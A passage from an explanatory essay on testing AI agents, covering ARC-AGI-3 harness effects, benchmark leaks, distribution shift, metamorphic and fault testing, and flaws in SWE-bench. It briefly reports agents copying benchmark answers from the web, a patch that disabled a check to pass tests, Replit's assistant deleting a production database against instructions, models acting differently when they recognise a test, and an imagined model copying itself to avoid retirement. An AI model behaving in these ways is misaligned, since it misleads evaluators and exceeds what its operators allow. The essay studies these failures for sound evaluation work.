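The foundation also made the private games different from the public ones, because it had concluded that secrecy alone was no longer enough. In the two earlier benchmarks, the private and public puzzles were so alike that a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are ARC's numbers for the colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. This is strong evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, although it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

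The private games have mostly different mechanics and are much harder for both people and AI. This makes them a better test of generality but a worse measure of overfitting, because even an agent that had never encountered the public games would probably still score lower on the private ones. The difference between the two scores therefore combines the generalisation gap ($L-F$ in the shop example) with a deliberate distribution shift.

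The same paper reports an experiment in which the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then ran these on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one of the new harnesses. On BP35 it scored 0.0 per cent either way. Neither game was one of the three, so transfer was very uneven. The foundation takes this as clear evidence that performance on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones, but the TR87 score shows that it sometimes does.

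### A perfect score on the public games

VISTA, the image-based harness that Wang and colleagues started from in their game experiments, also stores every past frame so that the model can look at it again. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a perfect score on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5, which needed 57 per cent fewer actions than the human reference. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.16 per cent for the same model on the semi-private games. The gap no longer looks like a huge case of overfitting once a third figure is added, which Han and colleagues calculated from ARC Prize's published scores for each game.

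| Harness | Games | Reasoning effort | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | 25 public | extra high | 100.00 |
| Official | 25 public | high | 40.68 |
| Official | 55 semi-private | high | 30.16 |

The difference between two set-ups on the same public games accounts for 59.3 of the 69.8 points between the first row and the last. Among other differences, VISTA allowed up to 2,000 actions per game, while the official test stops an agent that uses five times as many actions as a typical human on a level. Han and colleagues added VISTA's features one at a time with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 13.3 with the official harness. Replacing the text version of the screen with images raised the score to 47.3. Adding looser limits, a continuous conversation and written notes raised it to 70.1, and adding the stored frames and exact pixel values raised it to 99.0.

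None of these features is specific to the 25 games, and VISTA also beat minimal harnesses on other visual tests. On 39 puzzles about mazes and tangled lines, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 41.0 to 63.2 per cent. But Han and colleagues used the same 25 games to compare versions of their harness and to produce the final score. The researchers also acknowledge that both models may have been trained on the games, which came out before the models did. Only a run on the semi-private games would show how much of VISTA's perfect score carries over to other games.

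The remaining 10.5-point difference between the public and semi-private games under the official harness could come from the semi-private games being harder, from exposure to the public games, or from chance. Assuming a standard deviation of 35 points for scores on individual games, the standard error of this difference is about 8 points.

Other perfect scores on the public games should be interpreted with similar care. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Kepler, a harness that writes each hypothesis about a game as a program and checks it against past moves. Kepler scored 100.00 with Opus 5, but that score came from final replays after its developer had worked on the same games. The developer also reported that leaked source code had produced one invalid perfect run.

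### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, both from the semi-private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

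These are the best scores for each harness, reached at maximum effort for the Standard harness and high effort for the Provider Adapter. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 81 points at low effort. The games were equally secret in both cases, so familiarity with them is unlikely to explain the gap. Holding out tasks protects a score against tuning to those tasks, but the score still applies only to the harness that produced it.

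OpenAI had already objected to the official set-up. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent there because the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that it needed one standard procedure to compare models fairly. Both have a point, because a researcher comparing models from different companies needs the Standard score, while a customer who will use OpenAI's own features should care more about the score obtained with them. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

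### Replacing a used set

A score of 99.9 per cent also means that the semi-private games can no longer distinguish Astra from a better agent using the same type of harness. The Standard harness still leaves some room to measure improvement, with Claude Fable 5.2 now at 81.17 per cent. But each test exposes the games further. ARC Prize reported Astra's results for six effort settings with each of two harnesses, so it sent many of the same games to OpenAI's servers repeatedly. A set like this eventually needs to be replaced.

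New games are expensive for people to make. The foundation set up its own game studio and had ten members of the public try each game, accepting only those that at least two of them could finish. *Continual-ARC* (2026) describes a cheaper way. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 28 new games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, partly because nobody outside ARC Prize can use the secret ones. The researchers kept 25 games, 15 for learning and 10 held out. They treat clearly less learning on the new private set than on the public games as a sign that somebody tuned the agent to the public ones.

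Kimi solves 28 per cent of the levels in both the old and new sets, so the two match in difficulty for at least one model. But the researchers chose the new games using those same results, so a fresh run might match less well. The new games also rely more on clicking, several are versions of well-known puzzles, and no person has played them. With only ten held-out games, an agent that has learned nothing can score from about −0.14 to +0.12 on the measure of learning, so the test would detect only heavy tuning. A game written by Claude may also suit Claude better than its competitors, which matters if the set is used to rank models.

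### A leak that only the logs revealed

A mistake in the agent's own files can undo all these precautions. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. One agent, which handled airline customers in the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench, had worked examples in its prompt. The researchers later found that data leakage had invalidated this agent's results, and they excluded it from their analysis.

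The score couldn't have shown this leak, because a leaked answer counts as a success just like one the agent worked out. The researchers found it by using a language model to search the step-by-step logs of runs on four of the nine benchmarks. They also found agents looking up a benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts public datasets, and taking the answer from there. An answer published online isn't held out from an agent with web access, even if the model never saw it in training.

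The shop could check its prompt for this kind of leak before paying for any runs. If the developer pastes a good conversation into the prompt as an example, she should make sure that neither it nor anything else from the same customer is in the held-out set. Reading the logs would catch some of the leaks she misses, but an answer memorised in the model's weights may not be detectable there. Someone other than the developer should read the logs, since they contain the secret test's tasks.

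### Requests that the set never samples

Suppose the shop does all of this properly. It splits by customer, keeps the conversations secret from the developer and tests the agent once, on so many requests that the standard error is negligible. The agent passes 84 per cent. Let $w$ be the share of real requests that belong to kinds missing from the held-out set, $J_Q$ the success rate on the kinds it does contain, and $J_N$ the success rate on the missing kinds. Under the same test conditions, the overall success rate is

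$$J_P=(1-w)\,J_Q+w\,J_N.$$

The test measures $J_Q$ and gives no information about $J_N$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If gifts are the only missing kind and make up 5 per cent of requests, the overall rate lies between 79.8 and 84.8 per cent. If missing kinds make up 20 per cent, it lies between 67.2 and 87.2 per cent. The shop can't calculate the range unless it knows $w$.

The same limit applies to Astra's 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is a general intelligence. The shop's customers are less predictable than the games, and some of them don't yet know what they want when the agent sends the refund.

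## How is an agent tested under changed conditions?

A held-out set taken from last year's conversations shows how the refund agent handles new requests under last year's conditions. Next year the shop may face several kinds of change, and each needs a different test.

| What changes | Example at the shop | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | More disputed refunds after Christmas | Score each kind of request separately and recalculate the total for the new mix |
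| Wording of requests | "pls refund 1001 thx" | Give the agent one request in several wordings and compare the payments |
| Behaviour of users | A customer changes her mind | Have a simulated customer switch from a refund to a replacement after three messages |
| Tools and interfaces | The payment service renames a field or stops responding | Rename the field in the test copy, or make the service return errors |
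| State of the environment | The order already has a partial refund | Start a familiar task from that database |
| Underlying model | The provider updates it | Run a frozen set of tasks on the old and new versions |

The first five rows change the tasks or the environment. The last changes the weights $\theta$ without any edit at the shop, so CI does not start. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend automatic tests that raise an alert when an agent's reliability changes significantly. A daily test needs a strict threshold, because at the usual 5 per cent significance level it would raise about 18 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. A 0.1 per cent level would cut that to about one every three years, but the shop would need two and a half times as many tasks to detect the same drop.

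### The same agent at 84 and 67.5 per cent

Suppose the agent succeeds on 95 per cent of easy requests and 40 per cent of hard ones. On a test suite in which 80 per cent of the tasks are easy, it scores $0.8\times95+0.2\times40=84$ per cent. In January, half of the customers' requests are hard, and the success rate drops to $0.5\times95+0.5\times40=67.5$ per cent. The agent's policy has not changed, so a developer looking for a recent change that broke the agent would find nothing.

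The shop can predict the January figure by reweighting. It measures the success rate $s_g$ on each kind of request $g$ and multiplies it by $w_g$, the share of that kind among real customers:

$$\hat J=\sum_g w_g\,s_g.$$

This makes the estimate less precise if the suite has few tasks of the kind that becomes common. With 40 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, the standard error is 4.1 points for the original mix and 7.9 points for the January mix. A suite with 25 of each would lower the standard error for the January mix to 5.4 points.

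The mix of easy and hard requests can also determine which of two versions is better. Suppose a new prompt raises success on easy requests from 95 to 97 per cent and lowers it on hard ones from 40 to 35 per cent. Overall success then rises from 84 to 84.6 per cent on the suite's mix but falls from 67.5 to 66 per cent on January's. The new prompt is better only when more than about 71 per cent of requests are easy.

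Reweighting assumes that the success rate for each kind of request stays the same, which fails if January's hard requests are harder than those in the suite. It also can't account for gifts, because the suite contains none and so provides no value for $s_g$.

### Changing the request without changing the right outcome

A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct outcome, usually none, and checks whether the result matches. Software engineers use such tests when they can't easily specify the correct output. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, consider this problem especially serious for agents, because many different responses can be acceptable. But if an agent pays 20 euros for one wording of a request and 40 for another wording of the same request, the tester can tell that at least one payment is wrong without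 knowing which.

Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, adapts the method to agents by comparing what they achieve and ignoring how they phrase their replies. Each test has a transformation $\phi$ of the request and a relation $\psi$ that should hold between the final states. For a paraphrase, the requirement is usually

$$v(S_f,S_0)=v(S'_f,S_0),$$

where $S_0$ is the starting state, $S_f$ and $S'_f$ are the final states after the original and changed requests, and $v$ is 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 otherwise. At the shop, the procedure would be:

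1. Run the agent on a request and save the final database.
2. Restore the starting database and rewrite the request, for example by reordering the details or adding a remark about the weather.
3. Check that the new version still asks for the same thing.
4. Run the agent again and compare the payments and tickets.
5. Repeat both versions several times.

Each version of the task needs repeated runs because, with only one run of each, an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time will pass one version and fail the other in 32 per cent of pairs, even if the wording has no effect.

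An agent that refunds whoever asks would pass all these tests, because it makes the same mistake however the request is worded. The relation $\psi$ can also require a different outcome. For example, if the tester changes "I bought this kettle" to "my aunt gave me this kettle", the agent should ask for proof of purchase. This test would expose the gift problem, but only if someone thinks to write it.

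Gupta tried lighter and heavier rewording on 20 tasks involving scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9 per cent on the original requests to 88.1 per cent when the changes included paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. That is 14 more failures in 160 runs, eight per task, so two tasks that always failed after rewording would be enough to produce the drop.

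The Princeton study is larger. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and work with files, and on 26 airline tasks from TAU-bench. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each task with the typos and abbreviations of real users, and calculated

$$R_{\text{prompt}}=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on paraphrases}}{\text{accuracy on originals}},\,1\right).$$

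Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on TAU-bench, but several became much less accurate on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a misreading does less damage in TAU-bench because the agent has few valid actions to choose from. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps make the error worse.

Some paraphrases also changed the task. In one published GAIA example, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions both France and Paris, which removes two steps of the reasoning. In an airline example, written at a stronger setting not used for the main results, "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me", which an agent could reasonably take to mean hand luggage. The ratio therefore combines sensitivity to wording with differences in the task itself. It also compares only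 totals, so it would be a perfect 1 if paraphrasing made the agent fail five tasks it had passed and pass five it had failed.

### Making the tools fail

In fault injection, the tester wraps each tool in code that sometimes interferes with a call. In Gupta's procedure, the wrapper randomly chooses a type of fault, or none, at every call. For a temporary fault such as a timeout, it returns an error message. For some other faults, it runs the tool and alters the response, for example by supplying out-of-date data. The tester then grades the final state as usual and compares the success rate with the rate without faults.

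Gupta compared two harnesses this way. ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while Reflexion, which adds a step for reflecting on failures, recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta attributes the difference to ReAct's simpler retry logic, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

Rabanser and colleagues set their fault rate at 20 per cent of calls, and most models scored almost as well as without faults. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but stumble over paraphrases. Their published pseudocode suggests a simpler explanation. When the wrapper selects a call for a fault, it first makes up to three recovery attempts itself, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees a fault only if all three fail, which happens in

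$$0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3=0.021,$$

or about 2 per cent of calls. In a run with ten tool calls, the agent would have a 19 per cent chance of meeting any fault. Even if every fault ruined the run, accuracy would fall by only about a fifth, whereas the paraphrases altered every task. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents handle faults better than rewording.

Nine-tenths of these faults are explicit errors, such as a timeout or a "too many requests" message. An empty or truncated response is more dangerous because the agent can mistake it for a real answer. If the refund agent looks up earlier refunds and gets an empty list, it may refund a customer twice. At the study's settings, only about one call in 500 returns an empty or truncated response.

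Both wrappers also simulate timeouts without running the tool. In real use, the payment service may make the payment and then lose its connection before confirming it. The agent sees a timeout, tries again and pays twice. To test for this, the shop's wrapper should run the payment, return a timeout anyway, and then check that the database contains only one payment.

In fuzzing, a program generates large numbers of unusual inputs and looks for any that cause a crash or break a rule. Huo and colleagues mention two versions for agents, ToolFuzz for tools and ChainFuzzer for workflows that use several tools. The shop could fuzz its refund function with negative amounts, "40,00" instead of "40.00", and two order numbers in one field. After each call, a check tests whether any payment is negative, above 100 euros or higher than the price. When an input breaks a rule, the program shortens it to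 the smallest version that still breaks the rule and saves that version as a regression check.

This kind of fuzzing doesn't run the model, so testing thousands of inputs costs very little, but it tests only the tool. To fuzz the agent as well, the shop would have to alter customers' messages or the tools' responses and run the live model on each one.

Developers rarely test for such failures. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8 per cent of tests concerned security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those tests were about security.

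### The same task on a redesigned screen

Rabanser and colleagues also changed the format of the tools. A field called `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, 14:00 became 2:00 PM, and the tool's response was nested inside an extra layer of data. Most models again scored close to their normal level. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test database migrations, new versions of a service or changed page layouts, all of which deployed agents encounter.

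Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking can be much more sensitive to such changes. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six small apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, whose appearance and content they can change by editing a file. They ran seven agents on 15 simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in eight variations of the apps, including ones with a dark theme, a hard-to-read font and German text. Over more than 10,000 runs, the average success rate of Kimi-VL-3B, a small open model, ranged from 63 per cent in the best variation to 4 per cent in the worst.

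Each average comes from three runs on at most 15 tasks, so chance alone could produce a gap of around 20 points between the best and worst of eight versions, but it is very unlikely to produce one of 59. The agents' results were fairly stable within any one version, so repeating the tasks in a single version would not have revealed the gap.

The eight variations also include descriptions written to mislead the agent and text meant to attack it, which test something different from an ordinary redesign. A shop that only wants to know whether its agent will still work with a new colour scheme should look at the results for each variation, which Ullrich and colleagues report separately.

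### From answers to actions

Researchers often test whether a model is safe by describing a scenario, rather than placing the model in it, and having the model choose from a list of actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are weak evidence about the safety of an agent built on the same model. Inferring the agent's safety from them requires assuming that the answers carry over to the model's behaviour in a harness ("scaffold-generalization") and that this behaviour carries over across the situations of real use ("situation-generalization").

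The paper concentrates on the first assumption and describes four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent. The first is the input. In one invented questionnaire item, the model reads that an email announces its retirement tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. An agent in that position would find the email among lunch plans, office chat and a fire safety policy, and nobody would point out that it mattered. The second is the choice of actions. The questionnaire offers only a few options, while an agent can build its own action out of many tool calls, each of which may look harmless. Third, an agent sees the results of each step and adapts. Fourth, its harness may add memory and planning.

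The most direct evidence comes from other groups' experiments, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite. In one, models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents, without a special prompt to defeat their safety training. In another, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Some of the other evidence is less relevant. For example, a model with tools correctly answered 27.3 per cent of a set of questions about dates, compared with 3.9 per cent for a similar model without them. This shows that tools make a model more capable, but not that it would make different choices. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary.

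If the shop asks its model whether to require proof of purchase for a gift, the answer will probably be yes. That is weak evidence of what the agent will do when it has been told to be brief and is six messages into a conversation with an impatient customer. A wrong answer would be more useful, because it would give the shop a reason to investigate. The shop can also ask the question in several wordings. If the answers differ, at least one must be a wrong prediction of the model's behaviour.

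An agent might also act differently because it recognises a test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from other transcripts, and behaved differently when they were aware of a test. Suppose the refund agent asks for proof of purchase in 98 per cent of gift requests when it recognises a test, and in 70 per cent otherwise. If it recognises three-quarters of the tests and never mistakes a real request for a test, it will ask in 91 per cent of test cases and 70 per cent of real ones.

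An agent may easily recognise the shop's tests as tests if every customer is called Test User and every order is for a kettle. A metamorphic test can replace these details with realistic ones and compare the agent's results. A drop in performance would suggest that the agent had been responding to the unrealistic details, provided that the realistic ones don't make the task harder. If performance didn't drop, the result would be less informative, because the agent could be relying on another clue that nobody has noticed.

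Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking a safety test on "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave badly. If the test doesn't catch them, it isn't measuring what it is supposed to. The shop could do a similar check without training a model, by writing a prompt that tells the agent to refund whoever asks and then running its 50 tasks. The agent would probably pass as many tasks as before, which would show that the suite can't detect this fault. Even a test that catches a deliberately added fault may miss a model that hides its behaviour when it recognises a test.

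### Do the changes resemble real ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that researchers chose the changes, and real customers and suppliers may change other things. Ullrich and colleagues describe their variations as a "curated selection". *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that the apps in OpenApps are not copies of real products and lack their full range of functions. The typos in the Princeton study came from a language model imitating users. An agent could do well on all of these tests and still fail when a real supplier redesigns its website, or do badly because of changes that its users will never meet.

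Rabanser and colleagues defend their choice of metrics with real incidents. In one, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The researchers say that testing how severe its errors were and how it handled rewording could have revealed the weakness before release. But they matched their metrics to the incidents afterwards, when it is much easier to choose the right test, and they didn't run the tests on the systems involved.

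The best way to choose the changes is to take them from records of use. The shop can draw a random sample of past conversations, keep the customers' wording, restore the database to its state at the time, and inject faults of the same types and at the same rates as in the payment service's logs. If 5 per cent of requests involve gifts, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one such request, whereas the 50 tasks the developer chose included none.

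Rabanser and colleagues similarly recommend fault rates that mirror real shifts, though they set the rates in their own experiment themselves. Ullrich and colleagues took a step towards this by looking at which fonts, colours and languages are popular on the web. None of these studies tested whether conditions sampled from real use predict an agent's later success better than invented ones. Testing that would require trials with real users.

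The shop should also report the results for each condition. The figures here are invented.

| Condition | Share of requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 85% | 90% |
| Payment service times out | 5% | 70% |
| Customer changes her mind | 5% | 60% |
| Gift | 5% | 20% |
| All requests | 100% | 84% |

The manager might accept an overall score of 84 per cent but still refuse to let the agent handle gifts if it gets four out of five gift conversations wrong. Showing the score for the worst condition next to the total lets the manager make that decision. A random sample of 200 conversations would include only about ten involving gifts, so the shop should collect extra gift conversations and weight them by their usual share when calculating the total.

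The lowest score is partly due to chance, as was the highest score among the 20 equal prompts. If the agent's true success rate were 80 per cent in each of ten conditions, and each condition were tested on 50 separate tasks, the lowest score would average about 71 per cent. The shop should therefore retest the worst condition on new tasks before acting on the result.

Records also have limits. After the first message, each customer was responding to the old agent, so if the new agent replies differently, a simulated customer has to take over. The records also leave out people who gave up before writing to the shop. And if the shop plans to change its payment provider, its logs contain no examples of the new provider's errors, so the developer will have to write some based on the documentation.

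## Do benchmark scores predict success in real use?

A team that can't run all these tests may instead choose a model by its score on a public benchmark. Developers of coding agents have done this for years with SWE-bench, the collection of real software bugs that many of the studies above used. Maintainers of some of the projects those bugs came from have since reviewed patches that passed the benchmark's tests, so we can compare the scores with their judgment.

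SWE-bench is made of CI checks. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the fix and required at least one to go from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. An agent gets the issue and the old code but not the tests, and writes a patch. The grader runs two sets of tests on it:

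- The fail-to-pass tests $F_x$ fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed.
- The pass-to-pass tests $P_x$ are ordinary regression checks, with a median of 51 per task.

The score for an attempt is

$$R(x,\tau)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every test in } F_x\cup P_x \text{ passes,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The benchmark runs tests on an agent's patch, as CI does with a human developer's pull request, but in most projects a person then reads the code. Averaging over 500 tasks makes the score more precise, but not more accurate if the tests keep accepting the same kinds of bad patch. Jimenez and colleagues themselves warned that tests alone can't guarantee reliable performance.

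The grader also runs only the test files that the original developer changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task version, and ran all of each project's tests. On average, 7.8 per cent of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

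The researchers then had a language model write tests that would pass with the developer's patch and fail with the agent's, or the reverse. They found such a test for 29.6 per cent of the passing patches. Many of these differences are harmless, but when the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand, 22 were certainly wrong. In one case, SymPy, an algebra library, was rejecting valid points because it wrongly detected imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch turned off the check in the mode where this error occurred, so SymPy would also accept points that really had imaginary coordinates. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11 per cent of passing patches are wrong and that scores are about 6 percentage points too high.

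### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers may not want a patch even if it is correct. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study of whether maintainers would merge patches that pass a benchmark's checks. Four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by agents running five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and weren't told where each patch came from.

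The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches. METR treats the shortfall as noise in the maintainers' decisions and divides all merge rates by 0.68 to correct for it. It reports the gap with and without this correction, and the approximate rates in the table are calculated from those two figures.

| | Score from the tests | Merge rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
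| Divided by the human rate | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

Maintainers would merge about 39 per cent of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68 per cent of the human ones. After the correction, the agents' rate becomes 58 per cent, which METR summarises as "roughly half" not being merged.

The correction assumes that maintainers reject about a third of acceptable patches, whoever wrote them. But 47 human patches are too few to measure that share well. The 95 per cent interval for the acceptance rate of human patches runs from about 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the corrected gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are already part of their projects. If so, the 68 per cent acceptance rate is too high and the true gap is smaller.

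The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. How common each reason was varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the benchmark's tests clearly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches, because many of the additional patches that passed had poor code quality.

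Maintainers' strictness about style doesn't explain the whole gap. METR also counted patches as successes if the maintainer thought they were more than 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 per cent of the human patches met this looser standard, and the uncorrected gap was still 23.8 points.

METR's main caveat is that the agents had no chance to revise their work. Human developers usually revise their patches after a reviewer comments, and the study used the finished versions of the human patches. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it expects that better prompts would solve many of the quality problems. A team that sends patches back with comments should get more than 33 per cent of them merged, though reviewing them takes time.

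The maintainers also worked without CI and on old issues. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, but only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so one strict reviewer could explain the difference. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out that the study didn't include the models behind the recent enthusiasm for AI coding. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, wrote on X that improvement at the current pace closes even large gaps quickly. As far as I know, nobody has published the same comparison for current models. I expect a gap to remain as long as the tests don't check for what maintainers care about, but it could be much smaller.

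This study isolates one of the three differences between the score the shop sees and success for users. Only the grader changed, while the tasks and patches stayed the same, so the 24-point gap corresponds to $C-U$, the difference due to grading. Any loss from new tasks or changed conditions is additional.

### Flawed tests and remembered answers

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of them.

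| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions |
| Wide tests, which check things the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The original fix dealt with three issues, and the task describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4 per cent covers only tasks that a good model kept failing, which are more likely to be faulty, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the 500. That is still well above an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent. Brand and Denain (2025) made that estimate in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* after inspecting 40 tasks that none of five leading agents could solve.

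If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6 per cent. The best reported score was 80.9 per cent, which would leave little room to measure further improvement. Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1.

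To look for more such cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, using up to 15 turns to draw out details. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact change to a Django username check when given little more than the task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. This is good evidence of exposure, but OpenAI doesn't say how much it raised scores. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study in which models did worse on issues from outside the benchmark, but gives no figure for the drop. That result fits exposure, though those issues may also have been harder.

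Tests that reject correct patches push the score down, while weak tests and exposure push it up. Suppose an agent writes a good patch for a share $q$ of the tasks, the tests reject a share $a$ of good patches, and they accept a share $b$ of bad ones. The score is then

$$S=q(1-a)+(1-q)\,b.$$

Suppose an agent solves 70 per cent of tasks correctly ($q=0.70$), and the tests reject 15 per cent of correct solutions ($a=0.15$) and accept 35 per cent of incorrect ones ($b=0.35$). The score is then $0.595+0.105=0.70$, which equals the true share even though 21 per cent of the verdicts are wrong. We have no reason to expect the errors to cancel in a real benchmark, and we can't tell from the audits which kind of error is more common. Exposure raises $q$ itself, but only on tasks the model has seen. If all agents face the same faulty tests, their ranking may still be correct, but differences in exposure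 between models can also change the ranking.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent), and engineers working separately counted 249 (34.1 per cent). Both reviews covered only 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the rest.

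The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. By the lower count, only 72.6 per cent of the tasks are sound, so at least 7.7 per cent of the benchmark must be broken tasks that the top agent passed. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests barely check the requested feature, but the same review found that only 4.1 per cent of tasks were of this kind. At least the other 3.6 points must come from tasks whose tests require something that was missing from the instructions or wrongly described in them. An agent can sometimes guess such a requirement from the surrounding code, or it may have already seen the solution.

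### When a higher score does mean a better model

Benchmarks with faulty tasks can still rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The rank correlation between two benchmarks is 1 if they put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

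How much this helps depends on how far apart two models are. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.68 corresponds to an ordinary correlation $r$ of 0.70. When one model is $d$ standard deviations ahead on the first benchmark, the probability that it is also ahead on the second is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a lead of a quarter of a standard deviation this gives 57 per cent, hardly better than a coin toss. For a lead of two standard deviations it gives 92 per cent. A shop replacing an old model with one that is far ahead on many benchmarks can therefore reasonably expect a better refund agent, while a lead of a point or two tells it almost nothing.

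The calculation is probably too optimistic for choosing between current models. As Epoch explains, models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, which raises the correlations. Some pairs of benchmarks also have only five models in common, too few for a reliable estimate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the agreement between benchmarks to combine 39 of them into one number. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one underlying dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker dimension separates models that are good at agent tasks but worse at vision and mathematics from other models. The models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, which explains the title.

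The article offers two explanations for the large first dimension. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, so improving it improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but in the contingent one, a new model would handle the shop's refunds better only if its developer had worked on something similar. According to the article, the second dimension is slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

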